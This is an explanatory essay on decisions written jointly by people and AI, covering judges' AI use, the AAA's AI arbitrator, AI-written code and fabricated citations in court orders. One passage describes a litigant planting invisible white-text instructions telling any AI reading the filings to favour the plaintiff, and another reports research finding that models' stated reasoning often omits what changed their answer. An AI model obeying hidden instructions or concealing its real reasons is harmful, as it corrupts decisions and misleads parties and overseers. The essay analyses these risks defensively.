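# Decisions written by people and AI together: who is the author and who is the reviewer

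## What it means for people and AI to write a decision together

A consequential decision is one that changes someone's rights, money, health, liberty or opportunities, or that commits an organisation to a risky act. Examples include court rulings, arbitral awards, benefit and insurance decisions, medical orders and changes to important software. People used to write these decisions alone or with human assistants, but AI systems can now also write the text, including the explanation of the decision. In hybrid authorship, people and AI systems each supply part of a decision's judgement or text. Authorship here means responsibility for the decision, not copyright ownership, which is a separate subject with its own law.

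### The roles in an ordinary ruling

Suppose a warehouse worker sues her former employer for age discrimination, and the employer asks the judge to end the case before trial. A law clerk, a lawyer who assists the judge, reads the filings, builds a chronology of events and drafts an order with reasons. The judge reads the draft, changes two paragraphs and signs it, and the worker loses. She and her lawyer study the reasons closely because an appeal will have to show what is wrong with them.

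That order involved five roles. The fact-gatherer chose which events from hundreds of pages the order would mention. The drafter wrote the first full text. The decider settled who won, the reviewer checked the text before it took effect, and the signatory signed it, which gave it official force. Here the clerk gathered the facts and wrote the draft, and the judge, as far as the worker can tell, decided, reviewed and signed.

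A judge who has no clerk does nearly all the work herself. She reads the file, decides the case, writes out her reasons and signs the order. Nobody else reviews it, but if the worker asks who wrote the order, who decided the case and who is responsible, the answer each time is the judge. Judges have long used clerks, so the writer and the decider could be different people well before AI, although the record still shows one author.

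An AI system can take over work that a judge's clerk would otherwise do. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, uses AI. Rodriguez uploads the filings to an AI tool and gets back a timeline that would take a clerk 30 to 45 minutes or more. In a discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. In an area of law he knows well, he sometimes decides the case and then has the tool draft the ruling. He also does his own preparation, and calls the tool an extra set of eyes.

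Roles can also shift within an office without the document showing it. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued court documents that cited nonexistent cases and falsely quoted plaintiffs. The judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. In each case the judge was the reviewer of record, meaning the person officially recorded as having checked the decision before it took effect. But it was attorneys outside the court who noticed the errors, after the documents were issued, and alerted the judges, as Wu recounts.

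### Who utters, who composes, who is committed

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles that also apply to written decisions. The animator physically utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". A principal acts in some capacity, such as holder of an office, and often speaks for a "we".

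In most talk, one person is animator, author and principal at once. Different people can fill these roles when an interpreter translates a speech live: the interpreter utters the words, a speechwriter may have composed the original, and the person who gave the speech is committed to it. *Interactive Footing* (Goodwin, 2007) gives an everyday example. Ann tells some friends that when her husband Don saw the wallpaper in another couple's new house, he asked whether they had picked it out or were forced to accept it. Ann is the animator of that remark. Don is its author, and also its principal because he bears the social responsibility for the insult.

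In the worker's case, the court utters the order by issuing it, the clerk or the AI system has composed most of the words, and the judge is the principal, the person committed to what the order says. This division shows that a person can be fully committed to a text without having composed a line of it, which the word "author" hides. But Goffman was describing how people talk, and his account does not settle whether someone whom listeners treat as committed has done enough to deserve that, or whether someone else should share the commitment.

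Goffman's scheme fits decisions badly in places. His author selects both the sentiments and the words, but a judge who decides first and then has an AI system write the ruling has selected the outcome and left most of the words to the system. The scheme also has no role for a person who checks a text before it goes out. Goodwin objects more generally that a fixed list of roles misses how participants adjust to one another. In his example, Don sits next to Ann while she tells a story and smiles in time with her laughter. Drafting with an AI system can involve the same back-and-forth. A judge asks for a chronology, changes her mind on reading it, requests a draft, throws out half and asks again. She may not be able to say afterwards when she decided.

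### A scale of AI involvement

Because "using AI" can mean anything from a spelling correction to an automatic refusal, it helps to set the possibilities in order.

| Level of involvement | What the AI system supplies | What the person does | AI-drafted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language editing | Corrections to a finished text | Gathers facts, decides, writes the reasons | No |
| Summary | A shorter version of the filings or records, or a timeline | Decides and writes, partly from the summary | No |
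| Research | Rules, precedents or background facts | Checks the results, decides, writes | No |
| Draft after the decision | The first full text, with reasons for an outcome the person has already chosen | Decides, then edits and signs | Yes |
| Draft before the decision | The first full text, with a proposed outcome | Decides with the draft in hand, edits, signs | Yes |
| Decision with a human signature | The outcome and the text | Signs without weighing the case afresh | Yes |
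| Decision without a human signature | The outcome and the text, which take effect directly | At most sets up and monitors the system | Yes |

A decision is AI-drafted if an AI system produced its first full text, including the reasons. The class therefore starts with cases where a person makes the decision and an AI system then drafts the text. This definition is blunt, because a ruling still counts as AI-drafted even if a judge rewrites nine sentences in ten. But we can settle who or what produced the first full text by checking a saved file, while people could argue indefinitely about how much editing makes a text one's own.

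The scale takes into account when the person reaches the decision, which other scales leave out. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, has a scale for research and development work that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI system performs large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. These levels measure how much of the work the system does. In a ruling, that measure can mislead, because two words ("claim denied") may contain the whole decision and the other nine pages only defend it. The judge's role depends on whether she had decided to deny the claim before she saw those pages.

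The losing party usually has no way to know whether a ruling was drafted before or after the decision, or whether the judge merely signed it. She can receive the same document with the same signature in all three cases.

The levels above the AI-drafted line can also cause harm. An AI summary can change the outcome of a case if it omits a decisive fact or invents one. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a comment from a federal judge who had heard that a colleague tried to summarise a transcript with AI, and that the summary included a witness who had never testified. The story is second-hand, but it shows how an error at the fact-gathering stage could pass into a ruling written entirely by a person.

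### How common it is in federal courts

The comment comes from a survey that Northwestern University researchers ran with the New York City Bar Association. Unusually, it began with a random sample. The researchers listed 1,738 active federal judges, divided them into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and randomly selected about 29% of each group, which gave a proportionate sample of 502 (a stratified random sample). In December 2025 they emailed these judges a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 replied. Judge Rodriguez is a co-author, but only the Northwestern researchers saw the unprocessed replies.

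Of the 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 38.4% had never used any. 22.4% used one weekly or daily (17% weekly and 5.4% daily, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site). Yet when asked later what they used AI for, 51% replied that they did not use it in their work. Fifteen of these judges had just reported using a listed tool, three of them every week. Jaitley and colleagues suggest oversight or infrequent use as the cause. They also did not define "AI", and a judge who searches Westlaw, the legal database, may not think of its AI feature as AI.

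Most of the reported use falls short of drafting. Legal research came first, at 30.0%, and document review second, at 15.5%. On the AI-drafted side of the line the numbers are tiny:

| Use of AI reported by judges | Share of the 110 who answered |
|---|---|
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
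| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% share represents two judges, so sampling error alone would allow a true figure anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 6%. The questionnaire also had no question about whether the draft came before or after the decision. Three judges who spoke to Wu (Rodriguez, one in Los Angeles and one in Florida) said that they decide first and then use AI to produce a starting text. These are self-reports, and a judge who did the opposite would be unlikely to tell a newspaper.

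Judges' rules on AI use by their own clerks and staff vary widely. Of the judges, 7.4% permit and encourage it, 25.9% permit it without encouraging it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, 20.4% prohibit it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Some judges make exceptions. One who encourages AI use forbids it for the content of orders and opinions, and one who prohibits it lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Several judges did not know what their staff were doing. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to overstate it, which matters because clerks do much of the drafting.

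The survey had a response rate of 22%, and the researchers give a margin of error of nine percentage points either way for a question on which judges divide evenly. That margin covers only random sampling error, not any difference between the 112 judges who replied and the 390 who didn't. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say so. Among those who replied, 61.6% had used a listed AI tool. If none of the other judges had ever used one, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. The true share is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but the survey results don't show how far it is from 61.6%.

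In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Daniel Linna, who led the study with V.S. Subrahmanian, calls a random sample a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. It is better than a survey of volunteers, but random selection only controls whom the researchers ask. The replies make it reasonable to believe that many federal judges had tried AI by the end of 2025 and that few admitted to drafting rulings with it. The second finding is less certain, because publicity about fabricated citations in judges' own documents had given them a reason to keep quiet about such use. Comparisons between kinds of court are even less certain, since only six appeals judges replied. The study did not cover state judges, who are most of the judges in the United States.

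Some state courts may be further along. Learned Hand, a start-up that sells an AI tool for judges, told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its product. The company benefits from reporting a high number, and a court that uses the tool for research may not be drafting with it. The Los Angeles county court is testing the tool in a one-year pilot, which is for now limited to certain civil motions.

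### Software

Software companies are much further along the scale. A change to a program counts as a consequential decision when it commits the organisation to something risky, such as altering a system that many people depend on. The decisive step is the merge, when a proposed change enters the shared codebase. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

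A later figure is higher but harder to interpret. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at more than 90%. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a set of changes, so the two figures may not be comparable. Anthropic also acknowledges there that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The figure also serves as advertising for Claude Code, the programming tool Anthropic sells to the same public it is inviting to buy shares.

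Anthropic is an extreme case. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said that AI generated about 30% of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Fortune also cited a study in the journal *Science*, which found that about 29% of US programmers' Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, were AI-written. Both figures are old for this field. The *Science* study at least examined other people's code, and the gap between its figure and Anthropic's is a reason not to treat one AI developer as typical.

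An AI system could write every line of code while an engineer still decided, change by change, what to merge, so the AI's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the decisions. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produce. The company has added an automated reviewer, also Claude, to read each proposed change before it is merged. The same model may therefore draft a change and check it, with an engineer overseeing both steps.

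This resembles the judge working without a clerk, where one party did most of the jobs, except that the party is now a machine and somebody else's name is on the record. The worker who lost her case needs someone who can explain the reasons she was given and correct them if they are wrong. An appeal court needs to know that the person with the power to decide used it. A company that merges a faulty change must answer to its customers, and its engineers must answer to the company. When people and AI systems divide the roles in a decision, who must answer for the result, and to whom?

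## How an AI-drafted decision differs from a human-drafted one

The old answers about responsibility may still work if an AI system simply takes the clerk's place, but they may fail if it differs from a clerk in ways that matter to the losing party or to anyone who has to check the result.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, offers an unusually clear comparison. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private person, the arbitrator, decide their dispute instead of a judge. The arbitrator's ruling, called an award, normally binds both sides, and a court can enforce it. In November 2025 the AAA and its international arm, the ICDR, launched an "AI arbitrator" that drafts awards, and published rules for its use.

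### A claim before the AI arbitrator

Suppose an electrical subcontractor claims $60,000 from a general contractor for extra wiring. The contractor refuses to pay because their contract requires a written order for any extra work. The subcontractor replies that the contractor's emails amounted to a written order. Nobody needs to testify because the dispute depends only on the contract and the emails.

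The subcontractor files the claim on the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s online platform and pays $2,500. The contractor then has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the money and handles the case in the traditional way. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), agreeing means that both sides "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalises.

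There is no hearing. The subcontractor files its evidence and arguments, the contractor answers and the subcontractor replies, with ten business days for each step. The AI system summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries. If a summary stated that the subcontractor had no written order, the subcontractor could point out that it relies on the emails. The AI system also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster.

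The parties don't see the next steps, which the American Arbitration Association describes on the system's current web page, *AI Arbitrator*. The AI system summarizes the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and edits the summaries. The system then analyzes the issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback. Next, the system drafts a proposed award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing, and must normally finish within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The parties receive only the signed award. They have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator can't reopen the decision.

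The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now emphasises the human role in its AI arbitrator more than it did at first. In *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a fact sheet from the month before the launch, the AAA wrote that "every decision made by the AI arbitrator involves a human arbitrator". At the launch, in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it said that human arbitrators oversee, revise "if needed", confirm and authorise each outcome. On its current page, it advertises "100% Human Judgment" and states that only the human arbitrator decides the case.

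The AI system still drafts the award, and the parties still consent to its preliminary decision, as they did under the launch version of the rules, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025). The February 2026 revision added "revising as needed" to the arbitrator's tasks and moved the drafting from after the parties' submissions to after their feedback. "100% Human Judgment" fairly describes who issues the award, but it obscures the AI system's role in first working out the result.

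### The same claim before a human arbitrator

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Construction Arbitration Rules, Forms & Fee Schedule*, an ordinary construction case runs from filing through the choice of an arbitrator and a hearing to an award. Suppose the subcontractor and the contractor skip the hearing. The arbitrator reads the contract and then the emails, and at first she leans towards the contractor. Then she tries to write the paragraph explaining why the emails don't count. In one of them, the site manager tells the subcontractor to go ahead and promises to sort out the paperwork later. She can't find a good reason to dismiss that email, so she changes her mind.

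When an arbitrator drafts a decision herself, writing the reasons tests her judgement. An arbitrator in an AI-led case can read the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, but she already has a finished paragraph about it, and nothing in the process makes her try to write her own.

Human arbitrators can also use AI in ordinary cases, but under stricter expectations. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) summarises the AAA's guidance of March 2025, which requires arbitrators to check AI outputs against primary sources, keep complete control over decision-making, and disclose their use of generative AI where it materially affects the process or the reasoning. In the AI-led process, by contrast, the parties have agreed from the start that the AI system will write the first draft.

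### What the AAA claims to save

The AAA claims that its process resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less. Its estimates at launch were 20–35% for time and 30–50% for cost, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives the AAA's figures as 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would be a time saving of 40–50%, about twice the 20–25% the AAA claims.

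The AAA's figure of 30–45 days looks optimistic under the timetable in the rules. If the contractor takes ten business days to agree, the parties use their three filing periods in full and the arbitrator takes five days, the case lasts 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time for feedback on the summaries. The AAA must be assuming that the parties file early, or counting from a later date.

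The AAA also published its percentages before its system had issued any awards. In its October 2025 fact sheet it attributed them to "early testing", and it now calls much the same numbers "early results". As of March 2026 the system had not issued its first award, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by another law firm, Quinn Emanuel. The savings are plausible, but they began as a provider's projections for its own product. If they materialise, they will matter most to small firms, because a subcontractor with a $60,000 claim may have to go without an award if it can't get a cheap one.

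### A draft before anyone has judged

When a clerk drafts an order before the judge has decided, the clerk has still considered the case, but an AI can draft a complete award before any person has considered it.

A signatory who starts from a draft can ask whether it is acceptable, which is easier than working out from the file what happened and what follows from it. If the draft misstates the site manager's email, the arbitrator may notice when she compares the two, but nothing in the draft will prompt her to look for an email it leaves out.

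Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and safeguarding, describes the same problem with case summaries. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, he argues that once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it and not go back to the source. A summary can mislead without containing a false statement, for example by turning a witness's hesitation into confident administrative language. Hopkins writes from experience and offers no measurements. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) raises a similar concern that under the AAA's system, the arbitrator's work could shift from original reasoning to validation after the fact.

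Clerks' summaries leave things out too, but the AAA shows the parties its summaries before anyone decides, which a judge's office usually doesn't do. Ms Gitman of the AAA told Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, that parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator has misunderstood their evidence or arguments, and that this step helps to check for that. The subcontractor could restore its missing email at that stage. An arbitrator who edits the list of issues carefully could also form her own view before the draft exists. But the parties can't check the later analysis, where the AI system weighs the email against the contract.

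### Reasons that may not explain the outcome

AI drafting can weaken the connection between the published reasons and the outcome. If a judge decides first and then asks for a draft, the AI system justifies an outcome it didn't choose, without access to whatever persuaded the judge. If the AI system proposes the outcome itself, its explanation is more generated text, which may not describe what led to that outcome.

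In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning includes what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. It appeared 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

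Both models are now old, and a quiz with a planted hint is very different from a contract dispute, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often the reasons in an AI-drafted award are misleading. They do show that a model can write a coherent explanation that omits the deciding factor, and someone who read only the explanation would have no way to notice.

The reasons people publish for a decision can also differ from the thinking behind it. An arbitrator may rule against a party because she dislikes its manner, then write three pages about notice periods and sincerely believe them. A model is easier to test in one respect, because an investigator can run the same file again with one detail changed, such as the name of the company, and see whether the outcome changes. Nobody can do that with an arbitrator who remembers the case. The test requires the original file, the instructions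 and the same version of the model.

The bigger problem is that a person can approve reasons she didn't use. An arbitrator might glance at the result, find it sensible and sign. The award's stated reasons then don't explain why she accepted the result, and may not explain how the AI system reached it. A human drafter who rationalises at least had some reasons of her own, and a colleague could question her about them.

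### Fluent errors and repeated errors

A language model produces text that fits the patterns it has learned, so a court case it invents has plausible parties, a court and a year. A clerk who can't find a precedent is more likely to leave a gap or a note to check. People do misquote cases, but inventing one takes deliberate effort and can end a career. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Québec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator's reasoning rested on authorities that a generative AI tool had fabricated, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence*.

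A reviewer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a mistaken reading of a real contract is harder to spot. If one model drafts thousands of awards, it may make the same mistake in all of them.

Suppose an institution decides 10,000 claims a year and 2% of its decisions are wrong, whether a person or an AI drafts them. It then makes 200 wrong decisions in an average year. If hundreds of arbitrators make their mistakes independently, that total varies little from year to year. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the total would fall between 173 and 227 in about 95 years out of 100.

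Suppose instead that one model drafts everything, and that each year there is a 2% chance that it misunderstands a rule that every case depends on. In 98 years out of 100 it makes no mistakes, and in the other two it gets all 10,000 cases wrong. The average is still 200 errors a year, but the standard deviation is 1,400.

Real errors fall between these extremes. If *n* is the number of cases, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between errors in any two cases, the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]). Even a very small correlation has a large effect when there are many cases:

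| How errors relate to each other | Correlation (*ρ*) | Average wrong decisions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 200 | 14 |
| Slightly shared | 0.01 | 200 | 141 |
| Completely shared | 1 | 200 | 1,400 |

A more realistic shared error would affect one type of case. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims depend on approval by email, and the model never accepts an email as a written order when it should. The institution again makes 200 wrong decisions, but now all of them go against a subcontractor.

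Shared errors also weaken second opinions. Suppose a second arbitrator rereads all 10,000 cases, errs independently in 2% of them and corrects the decision whenever she gets it right. Both arbitrators would be wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, leaving four wrong decisions. If the same model rereads its own drafts with the same misunderstanding about emails, all 200 wrong decisions remain. Anthropic has Claude both write and review code, which carries this risk to the extent that the writer and the reviewer miss the same errors.

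Human errors aren't fully independent either. Arbitrators attend the same training and copy the same templates, so the correlation between their errors is surely above zero, and the table shows how much difference a correlation of 0.01 can make. Older computer systems have also spread errors through official decisions. Hopkins mentions Britain's Post Office Horizon system and Australia's Robodebt programme, neither of which used generative AI, as cases where people treated a system's account as authoritative before anyone had properly questioned it.

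The AAA trained its system on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). Gorer points out that if past awards consistently favoured certain clauses or industry practices, the system could reproduce that tendency. A shared error could therefore come from the arbitrators, and the system could apply it more uniformly than they did.

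But repetition has advantages. Two subcontractors with identical emails should get the same answer from an AI, whereas with human arbitrators the answer may depend on who hears the case. A shared error is also easier to repair than 200 unrelated human errors, which have no common feature to search for. If somebody notices the mistake about emails, the institution can search for every award that depended on the same point. It must still be willing to reopen old cases, and under the AAA's rules the arbitrator can't change an award to correct an error of this kind.

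### Questioning the drafter

A judge who finds an odd sentence in a draft can ask the clerk where it came from. The clerk may remember a document that the draft doesn't mention, or admit that he guessed. If he guesses too often, the judge can dismiss him, and later employers may hear why.

An AI system will also answer a question about its draft, but unless it has a record of the original work, it has to construct the answer from the text, much as an outsider would. The session may not have been recorded, and the developer may have withdrawn the version that wrote the draft. The AAA lists release notes for version 1.6 of its AI arbitrator, so the system behind an early award may already differ from the current one.

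*The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, a June 2026 article by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), argues for keeping a human arbitrator partly because AI does not bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability in the way a person does. The AAA's rules reflect that view by requiring the human arbitrator to disclose any bias or financial interest and allowing the AAA to disqualify her for failing to act diligently. A party can also object to her on those grounds. Once a case has started, a party has no equivalent procedure for objecting to the AI arbitrator, although it could ask the AAA to remove the case from the platform.

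For the losing party, the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Andrew Barton of the AAA says in Akin's *International Arbitration* that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". But under the AI-led rules, the parties agree never to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify, and the arbitrator isn't liable for anything connected with the case. The subcontractor can't question either the arbitrator or the model about the emails.

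The arbitrator is accountable mainly within the institution. AAA staff can ask her what happened and stop appointing her, and she has a reputation to protect in future cases. Clerks are less accountable in this way because they leave the court and forget what happened, and courts rarely reveal who drafted what. An AI system's drafts and instructions could in principle provide a better record than any clerk's memory, but only if somebody saves them.

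### Polish without effort

Ten pages of clear, specific reasons used to be evidence that somebody had spent hours on the case. The evidence was imperfect, because a person can write well about a file she has barely read, but writing the pages took time, and most people would have had to learn something about the case along the way. An AI system can write ten such pages in minutes, so readers can no longer tell from them how long anyone spent on the case.

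The AAA's prices give a rough idea of how much time an arbitrator could spend on a case. The $2,500 filing cost covers both the AAA's administrative fees and the arbitrator's pay. Even if the arbitrator received all of it, it would cover just over six hours at an assumed rate of $400 an hour. That may be plenty for a few emails and one contract clause, but a polished award would look much the same whether the arbitrator spent six hours on it or twenty minutes.

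Templates had already weakened the link between length and effort. A benefits office can send out four pages of standard paragraphs with only the name changed. But readers learn to recognise standard paragraphs and look for the few sentences about their own case. An AI system writes those sentences too. It can name the site manager and quote his email, the kind of details that used to distinguish a considered ruling from a form letter. Hopkins adds that a polished draft looks to reviewers as if somebody has already thought it through, and that under pressure they check whether it reads well.

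Losing parties now have to guess whether AI drafted the decision against them. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of an online game store asked a federal court in California to cancel an arbitral award, alleging that the arbitrator had handed over his task to AI. According to Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*, he cited the award's vague, repetitive wording and its incorrect facts, some of which nobody had raised in the case. He had also asked ChatGPT, whose answer supported his suspicion. The court had not ruled when Globes reported the case.

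The unexplained facts should be explained, whoever wrote them. The rest is weak evidence of AI drafting, since a chatbot's opinion about authorship is unreliable and arbitrators wrote vague, repetitive awards before chatbots existed. If an AI had drafted the award without inventing facts, he would have had even less evidence. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the same problem after a Canadian court set aside an award for overreliance on AI, since it is unclear how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious fabrications.

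### Secret messages to the drafter

A person and an AI system can receive different text from the same document. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case, a plaintiff without a lawyer put tiny white text on the white background of their court filings, where software could read it but people couldn't see it. The text was an instruction to any AI system that processed the filings to side with the plaintiff and favour reversing an earlier decision by the court.

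According to the National Law Review, the plaintiff described the hidden messages as an audit, but the court considered them dishonest. The messages continued after the court warned of sanctions, and later ones included a greeting and a link to a Nosferatu video. The instruction never worked, because the court doesn't use AI to decide filings and the judge read a printed copy. The judge revoked the plaintiff's access to electronic filing, so the plaintiff must now file on paper.

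The judge also acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare the decision, while checking the work and keeping responsibility for it. Hidden text could therefore matter even when a person decides the case. If a judge asks an AI system only for a summary, a hidden instruction to favour one side could still distort it.

The court compared the hidden text to a secret communication with the decision-maker, which the other side has no chance to answer. A clerk who receives such a message knows that someone is trying to influence him and can report it, while an AI system may follow the hidden instruction without alerting anyone. Wording that works once could also work in every case the same model handles, whereas a corrupt clerk can affect only the cases he works on.

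In the AAA's process, the other party can check the AI-written case summaries and might notice if one had become oddly one-sided, but it would not see a distorted analysis or draft award. The rules require parties to behave honestly but don't specifically address hidden instructions. A fairly simple way for the institution to guard against this kind of attack is to give the AI system only the text that a person would see on the printed page.

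### Comparison

| | Human-drafted decision | AI-drafted decision | How far people have the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First judgement** | A person weighs the case before or while writing | A full draft can exist before any person weighs the case | Judges sign clerks' drafts, but the clerk has weighed the case |
| **Reasons** | May be rationalised, but the drafter had reasons of her own | May omit what drove the answer, and the signatory may have had no reasons of her own | Largely shared; a saved model is easier to retest |
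| **Errors** | Vary more from person to person | Can include invented sources and repeat across thousands of cases | Training and templates also spread errors; repeated ones are easier to trace |
| **Questions afterwards** | Colleagues can ask, and the institution can discipline | The session or model version may be gone | Parties often can't question a human drafter either |
| **Polish** | Some evidence of time spent | Little evidence of time spent | Templates look generic; AI text can fit the case |
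| **Secret influence** | The drafter knows about the approach and can report it | Hidden text can work unnoticed | Bribery and lobbying are old, but harder to repeat at scale |

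## The view that whoever signs a decision is its author

A person usually signs a decision, whether a person or an AI system drafted it. On the simplest view of authorship, the signatory is the author, because she has the power to decide and, by signing, takes the whole text as her own. The American Arbitration Association relies on this view when it describes the human arbitrator as responsible for the award she signs.

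### Adopting someone else's draft

Adoption means approving someone else's draft as one's own and taking full responsibility for its content. Institutions relied on adoption long before AI. Government departments send letters in a minister's name that the minister never sees, and judges sign orders that their clerks wrote. Some judges ask the winning side's lawyer to write the order. Someone who receives a minister's letter can complain to the minister without finding out which official wrote it.

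Suppose the warehouse worker who lost her discrimination case tries to find out who wrote the order against her. An AI system built the chronology, the clerk wrote twelve pages from it, and the judge rewrote two paragraphs, one of which the clerk then tidied up. The clerk wrote most of the words, but nobody appointed him to decide cases, and counting his words won't help her appeal. If the signature makes the judge the author, the worker doesn't need to find out who wrote what, and a mistake in the chronology is the judge's mistake even if the software made it.

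The rule also stops the judge from blaming the clerk or the software. If authorship depended on who wrote each passage, she could disown any paragraph that turned out badly, even though she had the power to correct it. The rule also leaves her free to explore arguments in her drafts. If she expected the losing side to study them, she might stop writing down arguments that she could later reject.

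AI seems to make little difference to this. An AI system can't hold office, and the worker can't appeal against it. If a judge can adopt a draft written by a clerk who has never tried a case, she can presumably adopt one written by software, provided she checks it just as carefully.

That proviso is a problem because a judge's signature looks the same whether she worked on the draft for a day or not at all. This matters most clearly when the winning lawyer wrote the draft. The lawyer is paid to favour one side, so if the judge signs the draft unread, the winning side has in effect decided the case. A defender of the view could reply that a judge who signs a draft unread hasn't really adopted it. But then the signature no longer settles who the author is, because somebody has to find out what the judge did before she signed.

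### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

Judge Rodriguez says he sometimes decides a case before an AI tool drafts the ruling. This practice fits the view most easily, because his signature then records a judgement he had already made. He has an outcome, and presumably reasons for it, before he sees any text, so he can compare the draft with his own thinking and strike out any reason he never held.

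But readers have only Rodriguez's word for the order of events. He has at least described his method in public. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) records the cautionary comment this drew from an appeals court. Most people who sign decisions have given no such account, and usually nobody asks for one until something goes wrong.

### The Mississippi restraining order

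In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which bars public schools and colleges from requiring diversity training and from running programmes, courses or offices devoted to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June, arguing that the law violated their constitutional rights. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law while he considered the case.

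Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the order's errors, as the appeals court later described them. The order named 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs, though they had never been parties to the case, and two officials as defendants, though nobody had sued them in those roles. It cited written statements from four people who don't appear in the record. It also claimed, without evidence, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel DEI programmes.

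The wrongly named plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The order also attributed four phrases to the law that don't appear in it, including "critical race theory" and "race or sex scapegoating".

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day, the court took the order off the docket, its public list of filings, and replaced it with a corrected version still dated 20 July. The corrected version cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* as a 1974 ruling by a federal appeals court. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case and concluded that either it didn't exist or the citation was wrong.

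The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket because the appeals court would need a complete record, News From The States reported. He refused on 1 August. He attributed the problems to clerical errors and wrote that no further explanation was warranted, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

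Later that month Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he found that the law conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and that enforcing it would cause irreparable harm. He incorporated the corrected restraining order, including *Cousins*, into this ruling.

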